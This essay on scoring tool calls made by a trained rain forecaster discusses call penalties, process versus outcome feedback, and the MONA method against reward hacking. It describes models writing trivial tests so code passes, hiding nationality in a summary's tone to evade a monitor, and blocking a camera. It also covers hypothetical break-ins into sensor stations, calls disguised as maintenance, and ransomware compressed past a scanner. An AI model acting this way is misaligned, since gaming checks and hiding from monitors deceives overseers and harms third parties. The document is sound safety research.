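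With a penalty of 0.001 nats per call, every idle call, such as reading the feed a second time or emailing a newspaper, raises the expected loss slightly, while reading the feed once still lowers it by 0.315 nats. In real training, the effect could take a long time to appear. If scores vary by 0.1 nats between attempts for unrelated reasons, the penalty only matches the statistical error after about 20,000 attempts with the call and 20,000 without it.

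A penalty deters a rewarded call only if it exceeds the call's value, which depends on what the forecaster already knows. For a forecaster that uses the public feed, breaking into a station with its own sensors is worth 0.134 nats on average, but 0.253 after the feed returns "rain". A penalty of 0.2 exceeds the average value, but a forecaster that reads the feed before deciding will still break in on days when the feed returns "rain". Likewise, the archive is worth 0.295 nats on average to a forecaster that has the feed, but 0.508 after "rain".

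| Penalty (in nats) must exceed | Station with its own sensors | Archive holding the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| If the forecaster decides before seeing the feed's reading | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| If it decides after the feed returns "rain" | 0.253 | 0.508 |
| If the feed is down | 0.316 | 0.611 |
| On any yes-or-no question | 0.368 | 0.693 |

The last row covers every starting probability. A yes-or-no question has at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of uncertainty, and a reading that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of other sources, can remove at most 0.368 nats. An office that can recognize the harmful calls could therefore penalize each by 1 nat, whatever the circumstances. This assumes that the forecaster calculates correctly. A forecaster that wrongly reports 0.99 after "rain" has an expected loss of 0.956 nats, all of which the archive would eliminate, and the reduction would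 be larger for a more overconfident forecaster.

Applying the same penalty to every call doesn't work nearly as well. A penalty of 0.05 would stop the forecaster from using the interpreter to correct its arithmetic, which improves its score by only 0.030, but the break-in would still improve its score by more than the penalty. No uniform penalty can make the forecaster prefer the feed to the archive, because the archive always holds more information.

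Equal penalties also give the same score to reading the feed and to breaking into a station that relays it. A slightly higher penalty for using the station favours the feed, but someone first has to know that using the station is a break-in. A flat penalty per call could even favour the break-in, if reading the feed takes two calls and breaking in takes one.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Well before language models had many tools, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. For outcome feedback, they sampled 96 solutions to each problem and trained the model on those with the right final answer. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Human annotators then looked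 for mistakes in the solutions that had reached the right answer.

In some set-ups, a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) picked the final solution from 96 samples. Its training data recorded only whether each solution's final answer was right.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
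| Process feedback | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome feedback | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process feedback | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of feedback led to similar final answers but rather different reasoning, as expected if a final-answer score leaves the steps partly unconstrained. The difference in reasoning is less certain than it looks in the table, because the annotators often disagreed. For the model in the first row, the error rate is 7.9% if both annotators must find a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough.

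Uesato and colleagues were also surprised to find that the reward model's scores agreed more closely with whether the steps were correct than with whether the final answer was. When they trained the outcome-feedback model against this reward model instead of against final answers, reasoning errors fell to 5.5%. They caution that this may be specific to their dataset. In school arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict right answers also learns to spot bad steps. But a break-in at the weather station makes the right answer more likely, so a reward model trained on outcomes would probably score it favourably.

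### Charging for calls, and paying for them

In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed OTC, a training method that rewards a model for correct answers and for using few tool calls. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes OTC's aim as cutting redundant calls without losing correct answers. In theory, a small penalty on calls has roughly the same effect on the rain forecaster's idle calls.

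Published comparisons suggest that the loss in accuracy can be considerable. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports a 14.2% drop in accuracy for OTC on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. However, AdaTIR is a rival method, and the comparison is uneven because OTC was allowed three calls per problem and AdaTIR one. Fewer calls need not mean worse answers. AdaTIR varies its pressure on tool use with the difficulty of the problem, and on a set of competition mathematics problems it made 44.4% fewer calls than its baseline while its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points.

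The timing of the penalty may explain part of the loss. According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), strong penalties early in training can make a model learn to avoid its tools altogether instead of learning when they help. This would particularly affect a forecaster that starts out using the interpreter badly. Its early programs would rarely improve the forecast enough to offset the penalty, so it would stop writing them before it got better at it.

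*CARE-PO* (2026) describes a different weakness in OTC's reference point, which is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt from the same group. If every correct attempt in a group makes at least three calls, three counts as efficient, even if one would have been enough. This reference point therefore shifts as the model changes. *CARE-PO* also notes that an efficiency reward can make all the scores in a group equal. For example, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 0.1 per call, a right answer after ten calls scores 0, the same as a wrong answer after none. GRPO gets no training signal from a group that contains only these two kinds of attempts.

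Developers sometimes reward calls instead, to get a model to practise with a tool. Without a cap, this also rewards idle calls. A forecaster allowed 200 calls, as AlphaBet is, could earn 2 points from a bonus of 0.01 per call just by reading the same article repeatedly. That equals the full range of AlphaBet's Brier score. Rewarding only the first call removes the reason to repeat it, but the forecaster still makes one call on questions where it needs none. Rules about the format of a call have a similar flaw, because a correctly formatted call can be pointless.

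A final-answer loss gives no credit for a well-formed but useless call, so the forecaster has no call format to exploit. This is a decent argument for scoring only the answer, but it doesn't extend to a break-in that improves the forecast, because the final-answer loss rewards that call.

### MONA

Training adds the penalties above to the final-answer loss, so it keeps a harmful call whenever the call lowers that loss by more than its penalty. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove this trade-off.

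They designed MONA to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject. It targets hacks that need several steps, where an early action sets up a reward that arrives later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such set-ups because it trains each action to maximize

reward for this step + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA trains it to maximize

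reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a written rule. Approval reflects how useful the step is expected to be for the rest of the task, so the system can still learn long plans. But the overseer must judge the step without seeing what it led to, and later rewards never count towards earlier steps.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same reward for each step and differed only in whether later rewards also counted towards earlier steps, so better feedback can't explain any difference in their results.

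#### Writing tests and then code

In one environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. It earned a reward for correct tests and a much larger one if its program passed them. A separate model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem well. Since Gemini was already good at such problems, the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

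After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The model received a high training reward, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA received a lower training reward and did much better on the held-back tests. It also tried the trivial tests during training, but under MONA they received no credit for making the later program easier.

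#### Deciding on loans

In the next environment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. The model earned 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

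Ordinary training exceeded 0.4. The data favoured rejecting English applicants, and the model learned to describe them more negatively than Welsh applicants with identical finances, then to decide based on the tone of those descriptions. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its score dropped sharply. The MONA model reached about 0.4, and the same change didn't affect it.

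The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both models, so the difference didn't show in its scores. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality. The penalty therefore doesn't seem to have caused the concealment in this case, though it clearly failed to prevent it.

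#### Blocking a camera

The last environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. The intended behaviour is to push in one box. An agent that plans further ahead can block the camera with one box and then push in both.

The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box. As Farquhar and colleagues let training count rewards from more future steps, the agent blocked the camera more often. They also added random noise to the overseer's approval. With more noise, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise, at least one planning horizon gave good performance without camera blocking. In another test, they used MONA to train an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so.

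### What MONA gives up

A system trained with MONA can learn only long plans that its overseer recognizes as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. MONA would have had trouble teaching that move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Because of this limit, MONA's score in the loan environment levels off at about 0.4, where a perfect score is 1, which is what the researchers wanted in that case.

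The loss in reward depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn after each step. If approval equals what some expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to earn more in most cases. In January 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered low-risk enough to monitor and patch. The agents that attacked an outside company in July 2026 make that judgement look less safe.

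Letting the overseer check results would recover some of the lost performance, but it also brings back the hacking. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run in which a separate, fixed model made the decision from the summary. The summarizing model soon learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone again, because the tone influenced that model's decision.

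### MONA for a forecaster that calls tools

Nobody seems to have applied MONA to a forecaster trained on a strictly proper scoring rule, but the two fit together well. The office would score each call only by an overseer's approval, and the final report by the logarithmic rule. Because the final score never counts towards earlier calls, the break-in gets no credit for the 0.134 nats it saves. Deterring it no longer requires a penalty above that figure, or above 0.316 when the feed is down. The overseer only has to slightly prefer an alternative, which can be making no call. The report stays honest because the scoring rule alone determines which report is best.

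Under MONA, the office would miss out on any source whose usefulness its overseer doesn't recognize. Suppose air pressure at a distant airfield predicts local rain well, but nobody at the office knows it. Ordinary training could discover this by trial and error, but MONA wouldn't teach the forecaster to look up the pressure unless the overseer approved. The office might not lose much, because Ye and colleagues' forecaster improved mostly by using its evidence better, and MONA would still train that.

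MONA doesn't help if one step does all the harm, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In the programming environment, for example, the model could still write a program that checks for each test and prints the expected answer. A break-in can also be a single call, and preventing it then depends entirely on whether the overseer recognizes it.

They advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. This is difficult with a code interpreter, since one program can contain hundreds of actions.

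Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to show that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step. So a forecaster could learn to describe a break-in as routine maintenance. It could also keep a harmful habit from earlier training, since removing the reward for a habit doesn't always remove the habit.

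### What the scorer can see

Process scoring can only penalize what the scorer notices. If the forecaster asks the office assistant to make sure the gauge is wet tonight, the trace contains the message and a reply, but no record of the sprinklers running. The loan monitor read everything the model wrote but missed the nationality in the tone. Uesato and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about whether a step was wrong, even with full solutions to school mathematics problems.

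The office can partly answer this objection because it owns some of the tools. It can record every command at the network switch and penalize the forecaster for the command itself, even if the message that led to it looked harmless. This works for effects inside the office's own systems, but the office would learn of damage to the farmer's station only if the farmer reported it.

Better detection can also lead to better evasion if training rewards the results of that evasion. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that makes money by emailing ransomware while a scanner checks its outgoing code. Ordinary reinforcement learning might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses the ransomware. With MONA, compression would get no extra reward unless the overseer thought it useful. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics,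 which leaves resistant bacteria behind.

Penalizing a model for what it writes in its visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing what it does. Scoring the tool calls is safer in this respect because the program that runs the tools records every call. The forecaster can't leave a call out of that record, but it can still disguise the call's purpose.

### Harm penalties and consequence-invariant training

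A fixed penalty is the same whether or not a call does damage. The office might prefer one that rises with predicted harm, such as the estimated probability that a call will wipe the farmer's records. This seems to conflict with consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on the effects of the predictor's released answers.

Bengio and colleagues forbid any signal that rewards or penalizes a Predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired downstream consequences of deploying its answers". Read literally, this doesn't forbid penalizing a tool call for its predicted harm, because a tool call is not an answer and, in their design, the scaffold makes it. The requirement also applies only to the Predictor's training, so it doesn't cover a separately trained component that selects calls.

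Bengio and colleagues' reasons for the requirement support a broader reading. They want training to contain no preference about future states of the world, even a preference for outcomes other than the harmful event H. They leave avoiding unsafe actions entirely to the guardrail and scaffold at deployment. A network that learns to avoid calls because of their predicted harm has learned to favour some futures over others. If it also supplies the probabilities, that preference could affect them. The broader reading therefore seems right for a single network that both selects calls and supplies probabilities, while the literal one is easier to defend for a separate selector.

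MONA's overseer, by contrast, may predict the results of a step but must not use the actual results, and its approval often consists of these predictions. If the broader interpretation of consequence-invariance covers calls, it would rule out many natural ways of setting up MONA. An overseer who judged only how much a permitted reading should reduce the uncertainty about rain would come closer to satisfying both MONA and consequence-invariance.

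Penalizing a predictor's estimates of the harm its own calls will do is also directly dangerous. Suppose training scores its estimate h with the Brier score and adds a penalty of 0.1 × h to discourage harmful calls. As with the false-alarm penalty, the estimate that minimizes the loss is 0.05 too low. A 4% chance of wiping the farmer's records becomes an estimate of zero, and a guardrail that relies on the same predictor would let the call through.

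Using a frozen copy of the predictor to estimate harm avoids this distortion, because training can no longer lower the penalty by changing the estimator. But the selector can still learn to make calls whose harm the frozen copy underestimates, much as the loan model learned to influence a decision-maker that never changed.

With a fixed penalty for each type of call, the predictor has no estimate to distort. The office may have set a high penalty for contacting the neighbour's station because break-ins do harm, but the training signal depends only on which address the forecaster contacted. An auditor can check a list of such penalties in advance. However, the list covers only harms that somebody thought of, and few people would have set a high penalty for cancelling a gym reservation.

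The office could instead use harm estimates only at deployment, where Bengio and colleagues explicitly accept them as a basis for the scaffold's choices. This keeps harm out of the training signal unless training continues with the guardrail in place. Suppose it does, and the guardrail blocks most attempts to break into a station with its own sensors. If the final score counts towards the calls, training then rewards the selector by 0.134 nats for each request worded well enough to pass the guardrail. The office can avoid this by writing the selection rule by hand, or by training the selector with MONA, so that a better forecast never counts in favour of the call that produced it.
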